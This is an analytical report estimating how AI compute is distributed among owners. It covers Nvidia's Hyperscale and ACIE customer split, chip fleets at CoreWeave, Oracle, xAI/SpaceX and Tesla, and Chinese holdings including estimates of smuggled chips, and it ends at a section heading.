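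By mid-2026 SpaceX, which had bought chips mainly to train its own models, was renting them out as a public cloud does. In May 2026 the market research firm IDC (2026) discussed Anthropic's decision to rent from SpaceX instead of from neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius. Weeks later SpaceX agreed to provide Google with about 110,000 chips for $920 million a month. Fortune (2026) put the two contracts together at about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's entire revenue in 2025. Revenue at SpaceX's AI division more than tripled in a year to $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. *NVIDIA Wins Exclusive SpaceX Pact For Space-Based AI Servers* (Leong, 2026) attributes the increase largely to such deals.

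Nvidia seems to take a similar view. Its November announcement, which appears in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, mentions SpaceX's construction in the same item as new Oracle and Google cloud services.

Nvidia has not published its sales to the unnamed company, but subtracting the May table from the August one gives them for nine quarters, for a total of about $29.5 billion. The comparisons with xAI below are calculated from those differences, and neither Nvidia nor Munster has published them.

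For 2024, the unnamed company's purchases closely match xAI's expansion. xAI started training at Colossus 1 in July 2024 and had expanded the site to about 200,000 chips by early 2025. The unnamed company bought almost nothing in the quarter ending in April 2024, then $5.9 billion of hardware over the next three quarters. If a sixth of that went to networking and each H100 cost $28,000, the middle price in Epoch AI's older estimate, the company could have bought about 175,000 chips.

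The company's purchases varied widely in 2025. It spent $4.7 billion in the quarter ending in April, $0.3 billion in the next, then $4.8 billion and $8.4 billion. xAI began filling Colossus 2 with Blackwell chips in the second half of 2025, which fits the large purchases in the last two quarters. The $0.3 billion quarter is harder to explain because it came just before the first of those chips went into operation, but the $4.7 billion spent earlier could have paid for them. A company that builds one huge site at a time may well buy in bursts.

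The amounts also look plausible given xAI's known hardware, but only if many of the chips were not yet installed. The unnamed company accounted for 9.4% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the four quarters to January 2026. Nvidia sold about 9 million H100e in 2025, so that share is roughly 0.85 million H100e. Adding the 200,000 chips at Colossus 1 gives just over a million, about twice the 0.55 million that Epoch AI estimates for xAI. But Epoch's figure mainly covers chips already running, and almost half of the company's spending that year came in the last quarter. Without that quarter, the total is about 0.65 million.

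Munster's figures fit less well. The unnamed company accounted for $5.2 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the April 2026 quarter, or 6.3% of the total, while Munster's 3% would be about $2.4 billion. If the company is SpaceX, his figure for that quarter was less than half the actual amount, and SpaceX's purchases probably fell slightly in the July quarter instead of doubling. This is stronger evidence that his estimate was wrong than that he misidentified the company. He may, for example, have missed chips paid for by the outside investors who own part of Colossus 2.

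Oracle is the most interesting alternative candidate for the unnamed company, because the amounts fit it too. The unnamed company made up 5.3% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the year to January 2025 and 9.4% in the following year. Epoch estimates Oracle's share at roughly 5% for 2024 and 7–8% for most of 2025. But Oracle has run a public cloud for years, so it's unclear what change in its business would have moved it into Hyperscale in 2026. Oracle was also installing Blackwell systems at Abilene in the summer of 2025, when the unnamed company bought almost nothing.

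SpaceX is therefore the more likely candidate, but Nvidia hasn't confirmed it. The company's identity matters for the ownership estimates. Epoch's figures imply that the five hyperscalers, including Oracle, received about 57% of Nvidia's data center sales in the four quarters to January 2026. By comparison, Nvidia's Hyperscale share for the same period is 55% without the unnamed company and 64% with it.

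If the company is SpaceX, the five received at most 55%, and Epoch has assigned them roughly 0.25 million H100e too many. The share of the world's compute outside the four largest owners would then be closer to 36% than 34%. About half a million H100e would also move from the unnamed owners to SpaceX, without changing the total. If the company is Oracle, Epoch may have assigned the five too few H100e, and the share outside the four could be as low as 32%.

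### From 44% of sales to a share of all compute

The 44% figure counts only Nvidia's products, while Google and Amazon also have millions of H100e of their own chips. It covers three months of sales, not the hardware customers already hold. It also measures revenue, which includes networking equipment as well as chips. In the October 2025 quarter, networking brought in $8.19 billion and computing hardware $43.03 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*, so networking was 16% of the total.

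Networking sales probably affect the shares, because customers are unlikely to all spend the same proportion on networking. Some of the largest companies build their own networks, while many smaller clouds buy complete systems from Nvidia. No published figures show how much the proportion differs between customers.

As a simplified example of how much these factors could matter, suppose Hyperscale consists only of Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle. Suppose also that Nvidia sells $100 of data center products, including $44 to ACIE customers.

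1. ACIE customers spend 20% of their money on networking and Hyperscale customers 13%. That leaves about $35 and $49 for chips, so ACIE's share falls to 42%.
2. The discount of 5–10% for the largest buyers lowers ACIE's share a little further, to about 40 of every 100 units of Nvidia compute.
3. Nvidia supplies two thirds of the world's compute, so other designers add 50 units for every 100 of Nvidia's. Google and Amazon keep most of these. About 5 units go to owners outside the five companies, mainly as Huawei chips in China.
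4. Owners outside the five therefore receive 45 of 150 units, or 30% of all new compute.

Suppose these sales add 5 million H100e to a world stock of 20 million, of which owners outside the five already hold 29%. Adding 1.5 million to their 5.8 million gives them 7.3 million out of 25 million, which is still 29%. Even if they received 44% of the new compute, their share would rise only to 32%, because the older stock is four times as large as the new sales.

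The remaining pool needs one more adjustment because it includes Oracle and SpaceX. If Oracle still buys 7–8% of Nvidia's data center products and SpaceX about 5%, the owners outside the four largest would receive 57 or 58 of the 150 units (38%). That is somewhat above the 34% they held at the end of 2025, so their share may have begun to grow again. The estimate is rough because it combines Oracle's 2025 share with Munster's figure for SpaceX and assumes that Nvidia still supplies two thirds of new compute, although shipments of Google's TPUs have grown quickly.

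### What Nvidia gains from the split

Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang told investors in May that splitting the business into two categories would help them understand it, because it had grown so large. Gizmodo suggested another motive. The hyperscalers' spending commitments for the year had passed $725 billion, twice the level of a year earlier, and investors had begun to doubt that the spending would pay off. If a handful of companies cut their budgets, a supplier that depended on them would suffer badly. Huang told investors that ACIE would eventually be the larger category.

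Kress similarly said in August that customers outside the hyperscalers "will represent roughly half of our data center business". The headline of Estrada's article presented this as already true. The share was 45% at the time and 44% a quarter later.

Kress also said that venture capital investment in AI had exceeded $400 billion in the first half of 2026 and that about 70% of such money goes to computing. This is good evidence of demand for Nvidia's chips but weaker evidence that the buyers are diverse. Startups rent much of their computing power, and when they rent it from Amazon or Microsoft, the chips count as Hyperscale sales.

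A broader customer base would also strengthen Nvidia's negotiating position, because Google and Amazon can partly replace Nvidia's chips with their own, while a regional cloud company or a manufacturer can't.

But ACIE customers partly depend on the big technology companies. Neoclouds count as ACIE even when they buy chips to rent to Microsoft or Meta, so a cut in those companies' budgets would affect both categories. Some demand may also depend on Nvidia's help with financing. Nvidia (2026) announced plans with six investment firms to raise over $500 billion of outside money for AI infrastructure.

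## What filings and data-center records show about Oracle, CoreWeave, xAI and Tesla

Nvidia's sales figures describe groups of customers, so they can't show how many chips any single company holds. Oracle, CoreWeave, xAI and Tesla can be studied through other evidence, such as company filings, capital spending and records of individual data centers. The four companies held about 2.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 38% of the compute outside Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

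The evidence is much better for some of these companies than for others. CoreWeave has published chip counts and still reports its power capacity every quarter. xAI has only two large sites, and both are well documented. Tesla has disclosed only a single number. Oracle, the largest of the four, is the hardest to measure because its chip purchases have to be inferred from its total spending.

| Company | H100e at the end of 2025 | Main evidence | Newer figure |
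|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.1 million | capex and one analyst estimate | 0.51 million at Abilene alone, March 2026 |
| CoreWeave | 0.78 million running, 0.85 million owned | chip counts up to 2024, power since then | roughly 1.5–1.8 million running, September 2026 |
| xAI (SpaceX) | 0.55 million | chips running at two sites | about 1.4 million, mid-2026 |
| Tesla | 0.12 million (September) | company statement | – |

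CoreWeave's figure for September 2026 is a rough calculation from its reported power, explained below.

### CoreWeave: from megawatts to chips

In March 2025 CoreWeave filed an S-1, the disclosure US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. According to the filing, CoreWeave had 17,000 GPUs (the type of chip Nvidia makes) and 10 megawatts (MW) of power capacity at the end of 2022, 53,000 GPUs and 70 MW at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW at the end of 2024. For 2025 CoreWeave reported power every quarter but no GPU totals, so the number of chips has to be estimated from the megawatts.

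Epoch AI does this by first finding out how much power each chip needs. During 2024 CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW:

290,000,000 watts / 197,000 GPUs = 1,472 watts per GPU

The chip itself uses 700 watts of this, and the other parts of the server, the network and similar equipment use the rest. Nearly all the chips were H100s or H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. Hopper chips made up 95% of the Nvidia AI chips sold that year, and CoreWeave didn't install Blackwells until early 2025.

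A separate calculation gives almost the same result. An H100 server draws 1,275 watts per GPU, and adding 14% for other computing equipment makes 1,454 watts. The match also suggests that CoreWeave reports only the power used by computing equipment (IT power), since including cooling should have made the power per GPU higher.

The 2025 figures are harder to convert because CoreWeave was installing two generations of chips at once. Its capacity rose to 420 MW in the first quarter, then 470, 590 and 850 MW, an increase of 490 MW over the year. The conversion has four steps:

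1. Start with the mix of chips that Nvidia sold worldwide each quarter, leaving out the versions made for China.
2. Shift that mix to allow for installation time. The assumed delay is a full quarter in the first half of 2025 and about five weeks by the end of the year.
3. Assign each chip its power: 1,472 watts for a Hopper, 2,080 for a B200 and 2,258 for a B300. (The B200 and B300 are both Blackwells.)
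4. Divide each quarter's new megawatts among the chips in that mix.

This gives about 247,000 new GPUs with a combined 532,000 H100e. Adding the older chips brings the fleet to 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100e. CoreWeave had roughly 250,000 H100e a year earlier, so its compute tripled in 2025, about as fast as the world total.

Some evidence supports a shrinking delay in the second step. Early in 2025 CoreWeave told investors that it took three months to start earning money from a delivered chip. On its fourth-quarter results call, it said it had installed more than 50,000 Blackwells "within weeks" of getting access to a finished building. CoreWeave also had a strong reason to hurry, because a GPU cost $30,000 to $40,000 or more and storing a quarter's worth of them would have tied up billions of dollars.

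The computing power CoreWeave added depends heavily on its mix of chips. One megawatt runs about 680 H100e of Hoppers but around 1,200 H100e of Blackwell B200s. Filling all 490 MW with Hoppers would have added only 333,000 H100e, while using only Blackwells would have added between 550,000 and 600,000. The estimate of 532,000 implies that about three quarters of the new GPUs were Blackwells.

Epoch's range for the total is narrow, from 758,000 to 805,000 H100e. It allows for errors in Nvidia's sales mix, the installation delay and the power that Blackwells need, but not for CoreWeave buying a different mix from everyone else, which seems quite likely. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* describes the company as "consistently the first" to offer new generations of hardware. If it got more than its share of Blackwells, the true total could be up to about 60,000 H100e higher.

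### How well the checks work

Epoch compares its estimate of CoreWeave's fleet with the company's revenue. If a Hopper rents for $2 an hour and a Blackwell for $3, and customers pay for 80% of the hours, the estimated fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

That is close, but the check is a weak test of the count of the newest chips. CoreWeave reported adding about 260 MW in the fourth quarter, more than half of the year's increase. Those chips had only a few weeks to generate revenue before the year ended, so even a large error in their number would barely have changed the expected total.

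The second check compares CoreWeave with Oracle's Abilene site, which in March 2026 had an estimated 590 MW of IT power and about 510,000 H100e, or 864 H100e per megawatt. At that ratio, CoreWeave's 850 MW would support 734,000 H100e, only 6% less than the main estimate.

This match is less reassuring than it looks, because Abilene had 864 H100e per megawatt to CoreWeave's 919, when it should have had far more than CoreWeave. Abilene's chips are Blackwells, while more than half of CoreWeave's GPUs were still Hoppers, which do much less work per watt.

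Abilene's figures work out at about 2,900 watts per chip, compared with the 2,080 watts the CoreWeave estimate assumes for a B200. Abilene may have had spare power for chips that hadn't arrived yet, or Blackwells may need more power in practice than the estimate assumes. If CoreWeave's Blackwells needed as much as Abilene's figures imply, CoreWeave would have added about 190,000 GPUs in 2025 instead of 247,000, and its fleet would have been about 660,000 H100e, about 15% below the main estimate.

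So the published range is probably too narrow, mostly at the low end. The uncertainty is still much smaller than it is for Oracle.

At the end of 2025, CoreWeave also owned chips that it hadn't yet installed. Epoch estimates their number from the company's plans for early 2026, assuming that CoreWeave buys chips about five weeks before it needs them. Including them raises the total from 781,000 to 852,000 H100e. Epoch describes the addition as 79,000 GPUs, but its totals rise by only about 23,000 GPUs, so the 79,000 is probably in H100e.

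### CoreWeave in late 2026

CoreWeave's active power reached 1.5 gigawatts (GW) at the end of June 2026, according to The Energy Mag. By the end of September it was above 1.7 GW, twice the level at the start of the year, as EconoTimes reported in *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). The company had planned to reach 1.7 GW in December and now expects more than 1.85 GW by then.

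Converting 1.7 GW into a number of chips involves the same uncertainty about Blackwells. If all the chips added in 2026 were Blackwells and needed as little power as Epoch assumes, the extra 850 MW would support 950,000 to just over 1 million H100e, bringing the whole fleet to 1.7 to 1.8 million. Applying Abilene's ratio to the full 1.7 GW gives just under 1.5 million.

Revenue doesn't show which fleet size is right. At 2025 rental prices, the larger fleet would have earned about $3.9 billion in the third quarter, while Wheatley reported actual revenue of $3.66 billion in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (2026). But managers said that prices rose by about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, and that older chips cost 30–50% more than in the spring, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating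 Cash Flow* (2026).

Lower revenue at higher prices suggests a smaller fleet, closer to 1.5 million. But many customers were presumably still paying prices agreed earlier, and some of the new chips may not have started generating revenue yet.

CoreWeave may also own many more chips than it runs. It spent $14.5 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter, more than it had forecast because it brought deliveries forward, but it added only about 200 MW of active power. That is enough for roughly 90,000 Blackwells, which would cost less than $5 billion including networking. If half of the remaining $10 billion was spent on chips at similar prices, CoreWeave bought another 100,000 GPUs, or 250,000 H100e, that weren't running by the end of September.

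Contracted power is a poor guide to how much computing power a company holds, because it can contract for electricity without having bought the chips to use it. CoreWeave had contracts for more than 4.6 GW at the end of September, but about 2.9 GW of that wasn't running. More than 1.3 GW of the contracted power is outside the United States, in countries including India, Indonesia and Spain, and Global Data Center Hub points out that CoreWeave hasn't disclosed how much of that is running.

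### Oracle: an estimate from total spending

Oracle has no GPU count comparable to CoreWeave's, so the estimate of 1.1 million H100e depends mainly on Oracle's total spending and the share that probably goes to Nvidia.

Oracle's capex rose from about $7 billion a year in 2022 and 2023 to $11 billion in 2024 and about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025. Microsoft, Meta and Oracle were spending in a ratio of roughly 3:2:1. If they had bought Nvidia hardware in the same proportions, Oracle would have accounted for 6% of Nvidia's data center sales.

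Epoch AI raises that to 7–8% because the vast majority of Oracle's capex goes to computing equipment, whereas Meta also pays for land and buildings. So a dollar of Oracle's capex should buy more chips. But Oracle has said that AI isn't the only reason its cloud business is growing, so some of the equipment must be for ordinary computing.

The adjustment may be too cautious. Nvidia's data center revenue in the four quarters to October 2025 was $167 billion. Of that, 7–8% is about $12.5 billion, or a little over a third of Oracle's capex. The same calculation gives 30% for Meta. The gap is surprisingly small, given that Oracle spends almost all its capex on equipment and Meta doesn't.

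Nvidia's statements limit how much higher Oracle's share could be. For much of 2025, Nvidia said that large cloud providers made up about half of its data center revenue. Epoch estimates that Microsoft, Amazon and Google account for 39%, which leaves at most about 11% for Oracle.

The Abilene data center puts a lower limit on Oracle's share of Nvidia's AI chips. Oracle had about 100,000 Blackwells, or 250,000 H100e, installed there by September 2025. If its share had been below 4%, it wouldn't have had enough new chips to fill Abilene, even with none going to other sites. If it bought 7–8%, it received just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of the year, so about half of them went to Abilene. That is plausible, since OpenAI, which uses the site, is the largest of Oracle's many cloud customers.

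A share of 4% to 11% in 2025 would put Oracle's total at roughly 0.8 to 1.4 million H100e at the end of the year. The middle of that range is more likely than the ends, but the range is wide for the largest owner in the remaining pool. If the true figure is near the top, the unnamed owners have fewer chips by the same amount, and the share held outside the four largest companies doesn't change.

Oracle's earlier purchases are even less certain, though they matter less because the fleet was small. In October 2022 Nvidia announced that Oracle would add "tens of thousands" of A100s and H100s. The only figure for 2024 is Omdia's estimate of 125,000 Hoppers. SemiAnalysis found that Oracle leased more than 2 GW of US data center capacity between November 2023 and January 2025, more than any other company, but this shows how much Oracle planned to build rather than how many chips it had.

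Press reports about Abilene show why a single large number can mislead. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for the site, each a Blackwell sold with Nvidia's own processor. Complete GB200 racks usually cost less than $50,000 per GPU, so 400,000 should cost around $20 billion. The $40 billion may include a later expansion or equipment other than computers. Epoch also notes that Oracle's total capital spending was too small for it to have spent that much on one site so far.

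Abilene's estimated capacity doubled in six months, reaching 510,000 H100e in March 2026. By April, Oracle hadn't finished installing the 400,000 GPUs planned for the site. Once installed, they would bring the site to about 1 million H100e, nearly as much as Oracle owned in total at the end of 2025.

### xAI: counting the chips that are running

xAI merged into SpaceX in February 2026, as the technology investor Tomasz Tunguz notes in an analysis of SpaceX's S-1. SpaceX filed that document in May and later sold shares to the public, so a company that had published chip counts when it pleased now has to report to investors every quarter. SpaceX's *S-1* (2026) presents the merger as a way to combine its rockets and satellites with xAI's models and eventually put AI computers in orbit. For now, nearly all the chips are on the ground near Memphis.

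The estimate for the end of 2025 adds up what was running at two sites:

- Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells, for about 276,000 H100e.
- Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s, for about 278,000 H100e.

The total is 554,000 H100 equivalents. The chip counts for Colossus 1 come from company statements and are fairly reliable. Dates are less certain because SpaceX's filings don't give exact start dates for each part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses satellite images to help estimate those dates. The first 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 were running by October 2025, and a second 110,000 by April 2026. The site still appeared to have only the first group in January, though Epoch estimates a one-in-three chance that some of the second group was running by the end of December.

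Counting running chips reliably measures how much computing power xAI could use, but understates how much it owned. If xAI had already received the second group of 110,000 Blackwells by New Year, it owned about 830,000 H100e, 50% more than the estimate. If the customer Nvidia moved between categories is SpaceX, Nvidia's sales to it also suggest that xAI had bought far more than it was running.

xAI also built a smaller data center in Atlanta with about 12,000 GPUs, which the 554,000 leaves out.

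Epoch assigns all of Colossus 2 to xAI, although the site is jointly owned. The site held half of xAI's running compute at the end of 2025, so xAI's figure could be considerably lower if compute were counted by legal ownership. The total held outside Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would stay the same as long as none of those four is an investor in the site.

### What SpaceX's filings add

SpaceX has disclosed that it had 1.0 GW of power capacity on 31 March 2026, which roughly fits the chip count. At the power per chip that Epoch uses for CoreWeave, all the chips at the two sites in April would need about 0.83 GW. The difference could be due to rounding, hardware that was powered but not yet counted, or an underestimate of Blackwells' power needs, of which there are also signs at Abilene.

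A depreciation figure in the S-1 also allows a rough check of the estimate. SpaceX's GPU depreciation, the amount by which it writes down the value of its chips each year, rose by $1.67 billion in 2025. Epoch puts the 2024 depreciation on Colossus 1 at very roughly $300 million, so the 2025 total was probably about $2 billion. If SpaceX writes off its chips over six years, as Epoch assumes, the chips it had in service during 2025 cost about $12 billion on average. The chips in the estimate would have cost only about $8 billion on average, assuming $28,000 for a Hopper and $45,000 for a Blackwell. Either the fleet was larger than estimated, or SpaceX writes off its chips over about four years.

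SpaceX's chips can't be counted by dividing revenue by a rental price, as Epoch does for CoreWeave, because SpaceX reports a single figure for AI revenue. That figure combines computing leases with advertising and subscriptions on the social network X, and it now also includes revenue from Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX bought in 2026. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) put the total at $7.6 billion for the third quarter.

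Epoch estimated in September that Colossus 1 and 2 together had reached about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026. That is two and a half times the figure for the end of 2025 and more than Oracle's estimated fleet on that date. It would mean that SpaceX switched on about 225,000 more Blackwells within a few months of April. This is believable because Leong reported AI capex of $15.83 billion for the second quarter alone, and 225,000 Blackwells would cost at most about $11 billion.

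Epoch expects Colossus 2 to reach about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, which would bring SpaceX's total to almost 2.1 million with Colossus 1. SpaceX is targeting 2 GW of computing capacity by the end of 2026. If the second gigawatt consists of Blackwells, the full 2 GW would be about 2 million H100e, fairly close to Epoch's forecast.

SpaceX expects to have up to 10 GW by the end of 2027, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). If it meets this year's target, reaching 10 GW would require it to build four times as much in 2027 as in its whole history until then. SpaceX has announced that it will buy GPUs only from Nvidia, so estimating its future chip count from its power capacity should be simpler than for a company with several suppliers.

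### Tesla: one number without a method

Tesla's figure of 120,000 H100e for training comes from an investor presentation in 2025, and Epoch uses the number as given.

Tesla didn't explain how it converted its chips into H100 equivalents (H100e). If it compared peak speeds, 120,000 H100e could be 120,000 Hoppers or fewer than 50,000 Blackwells. But it might have used another measure. These estimates count an H200 as one H100e because it has the same peak speed as an H100. Its extra memory makes it faster for some work, so a company that measured how quickly its own models trained could reasonably count it as more than one.

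The word "training" is also a little vague. Epoch takes it to include all the computing Tesla uses for research and development. It thinks most or all of the chips come from Nvidia.

The ownership estimates cover only leading data-center chips, so they exclude the processors in Tesla's cars. Including those processors would make Tesla hard to compare with other owners, whose totals don't include the chips in phones, cars or other devices they sell. It would also count hardware that nobody could gather in one place to train a large model.

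Even if Tesla's true capacity was 50% higher or lower than it stated, the remaining pool would change by less than 1%. For anyone interested in Tesla itself, the bigger weakness is that the figure is more than a year old, and many owners have at least doubled their compute since then.

### What the filings can't reach

Filings can show changes that the worldwide estimate, which ends in December 2025, does not yet cover. CoreWeave and SpaceX have reported several times since then, and their combined running compute has grown by about 1.5 million H100e or more. Some of those chips were probably already in storage at the end of 2025, but the total held outside Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon must still have grown by more than a million H100e, even if no other owner outside those four bought any chips.

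Unlike sales data, filings also separate chips that are running from chips that have only been paid for. The difference matters to anyone who wants to rent computing power now.

Companies tend to disclose the best details only once. CoreWeave's GPU totals come from the S-1 it filed before going public, and they end in 2024, just before it started installing Blackwells. Every later estimate therefore relies on assumptions about Blackwells, which those totals don't include.

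Private neoclouds don't have to publish even their power capacity. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined, which gives a rough idea of their size. CoreWeave benefits from that comparison, which may refer to power or revenue instead of compute. If it holds for compute, those 15 companies together had at most 0.85 million H100e at the end of 2025.

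The unnamed owners held about 3.2 million H100e. More than 2.3 million would therefore belong to smaller neoclouds, clouds in other parts of the world, ordinary businesses, research laboratories and buyers of smuggled chips. That is more than Oracle and CoreWeave held combined.

Counting clusters one by one could fill part of this gap. Air Street Press counts Nvidia GPUs by owner and separates those already deployed from those being installed or merely announced. It also avoids counting a cluster twice when one company owns it and another rents it. But this method only covers clusters that someone has made public, and a private cloud with a few thousand GPUs in a leased building may never be disclosed.

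## How much Chinese firms hold

Chinese companies held about 1.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, just over 5% of the world's compute, but that figure counts only chips bought through official channels. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought another 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e into China. Some of the 3.2 million H100e with no named owner are almost certainly there. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, but those are counted under their foreign owners.

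### Chips bought through official channels

Epoch AI calculates the Chinese total from chip sales. The total covers companies, not the state, and consists of about 0.7 million H100e of Huawei's Ascend chips and 0.4 million H100e of Nvidia's chips.

The Nvidia chips fall into groups that follow the history of US export controls. Until October 2022, Chinese customers could buy the same chips as anyone else, and Epoch estimates that they bought 10–20% of Nvidia's A100s. The chips Nvidia sold worldwide in 2022 total only about 270,000 H100e, so this first group probably amounts to no more than 50,000 H100e.

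Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 to stay within the new limits. It never published their sales, so Epoch infers them from Chinese customers' purchases at the time. After the US tightened the limits in October 2023, Nvidia released the slower H20. Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion of H20s before the US began requiring a licence for them in April 2025. Those H20s amount to about 220,000 H100e, more than half of the official Nvidia total. Subtracting the H20s and A100s from that total leaves very roughly 140,000 H100e for the A800 and H800.

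The H20 figures work out to about $80,000 per H100e, nearly three times what an actual H100 cost. An H20 performs only about 15% as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so the 220,000 H100e were around 1.5 million physical chips. But the H20 has more and faster memory than the H100, which helps a lot with inference. Chinese companies are unlikely to have paid so much otherwise. The official total probably understates what these chips can do, at least for inference.

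AMD's share is small. In 2025 it sold $390 million of the MI308X, its chip for the China market, or about 32,500 chips at Epoch's assumed price of $12,000 each.

### Huawei's lead over Nvidia

In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, while about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally, according to Epoch AI. A year later Huawei had become the larger source of computing power in China, partly because official Nvidia exports had paused.

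This ranking uses rated speeds, which Epoch AI warns may not reflect real performance. If Ascend chips achieved less than about 57% as much of their rated speed as Nvidia's chips did, the official Nvidia chips would provide more computing power.

Huawei's lead also disappears when smuggled chips are included, because nearly all of those are Nvidia's. Even the low estimate of smuggled chips, 290,000 H100e, brings Nvidia's total in China to about 700,000, level with Huawei's. The median estimate brings it to over a million.

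The Huawei figure is uncertain because it relies on analysts' estimates and press reports of how many chips Huawei makes, and on Epoch's assumption that Huawei sold them all to Chinese customers. The buyers probably were Chinese, because those in most other countries can get better chips from Nvidia, and the US government has warned that using Ascend chips may bring criminal penalties. It is less clear that Huawei sold every chip it made. If a fifth were unsold, the Chinese total would be 140,000 H100e lower and China's share would fall below 5%.

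Much of Huawei's output of Ascend AI chips in 2024 and 2025 depended on a stock of dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip) made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. SemiAnalysis expected the stock to run out but thought that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could replace it. SemiAnalysis estimated that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough to make millions of Ascend dies, and that SMIC would have capacity for at least 45,000 a month across all its advanced chips. If that forecast was right, Huawei should have been able to keep increasing its output in 2026.

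Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power has been falling even though their total has grown. The world's total roughly tripled in 2025, so Chinese companies would have had to roughly triple theirs to keep the same share.

The ownership data leave out chips designed by Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu. Epoch also hasn't divided the Chinese total among Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and state-backed computing centers, so it's hard to compare any one Chinese company with an American one. But the total limits how much one company could have held. A company with half of all the officially bought compute in China would have had about as much as xAI.

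### Two ways to estimate smuggling

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI therefore makes two estimates of smuggling, one from evidence of diversion outside China and the other from evidence of resale inside it.

To estimate diversion, Epoch listed the allegations in indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025. The smallest involves six chips linked to a college student, and the largest involves tens of thousands. Together they add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for nine-tenths of that computing power.

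The largest case involves Supermicro, an American server maker. US prosecutors accuse several of its employees of sending $2.5 billion of servers, with around 80,000 chips (141,000 H100e), to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment lists only $510 million of servers as arriving there, but prosecutors also allege that most of the servers the front company ordered for the defendants went to China. Epoch counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion as having arrived.

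The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to Bloomberg, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would equal about 111,000 H100e in computing power. Epoch allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the US Justice Department was still running a criminal investigation in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

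Courts have confirmed far less than the alleged total. In one case on Epoch's list, involving a company called Hao Global, a plea deal covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, under 1% of that total.

Epoch then adjusts the allegations for errors and for smuggling that nobody has discovered. It assumes that reports are about 80% accurate and that journalists and investigators have found about a quarter of the diverted chips. A rough version of the calculation goes like this:

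1. Count three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the smaller cases. This gives about 190,000 H100e.
2. Multiply by 0.8 for accuracy, which leaves about 150,000.
3. Divide by 0.25 for undetected smuggling, which gives about 600,000.

Epoch's median estimate for diversion is 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Almost all of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. With 80% detection, the rough calculation gives 190,000, and with 10% it gives 1.5 million. Nobody knows the real rate. Epoch based its guess of 25% partly on tax evasion, where investigators detect about 25% of cases, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. Those are sensible comparisons, but the rate for chip smuggling could easily be different.

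The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling smuggled chips isn't illegal in China, so vendors advertise, and reporters from The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times each found 70 to 100 of them in 2024. Epoch uses a range of 38 to 150 vendors for that year, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. The midpoints of these ranges (geometric means) are 75 vendors and 1,600 chips, which gives a total of about 120,000 chips. Epoch thinks about 18% of smuggled chips bypass these vendors, which raises the total to around 145,000.

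For 2025, Epoch allows for much larger vendors during the months when the US blocked the H20. The Financial Times found that vendors sold over $1 billion of smuggled chips between April and July, including about $400 million through one reseller. Over both years, the resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch combines the two estimates by averaging their simulated results, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure because a few very high results pull the averages up.

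Averaging the two estimates also narrows the range, to between 290,000 and 1.6 million. That narrowing would be fully justified only if the estimates were independent, but some of the same cases appear in both. Supermicro servers were also popular on the black market that the Financial Times described, so some of the chips in the indictment may be the same ones its reporters found on sale. A low end nearer 200,000 would be reasonable.

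### How the estimates compare

Before Epoch, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024, in a working paper for CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. They found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The quantities that some sellers gave implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist considered these data patchy and probably unreliable. Their median estimate for the year was about 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000.

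Epoch estimates that 169,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. The gap between its estimate and CNAS's is wider in computing power, at 159,000 H100e compared with 103,000, because Epoch thinks more of the chips were H100s and H200s and fewer were old A100s. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025 and got 452,000 H100e for the two years together. Epoch's two-year total is higher, mainly because Epoch assumes about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

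The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it seems. Zakaria started from the CNAS number, and Epoch took much of its resale method from CNAS, including the number of vendors in 2024 and the range of sales per vendor. Only the diversion estimate is largely independent.

### Whose total the smuggled chips come from

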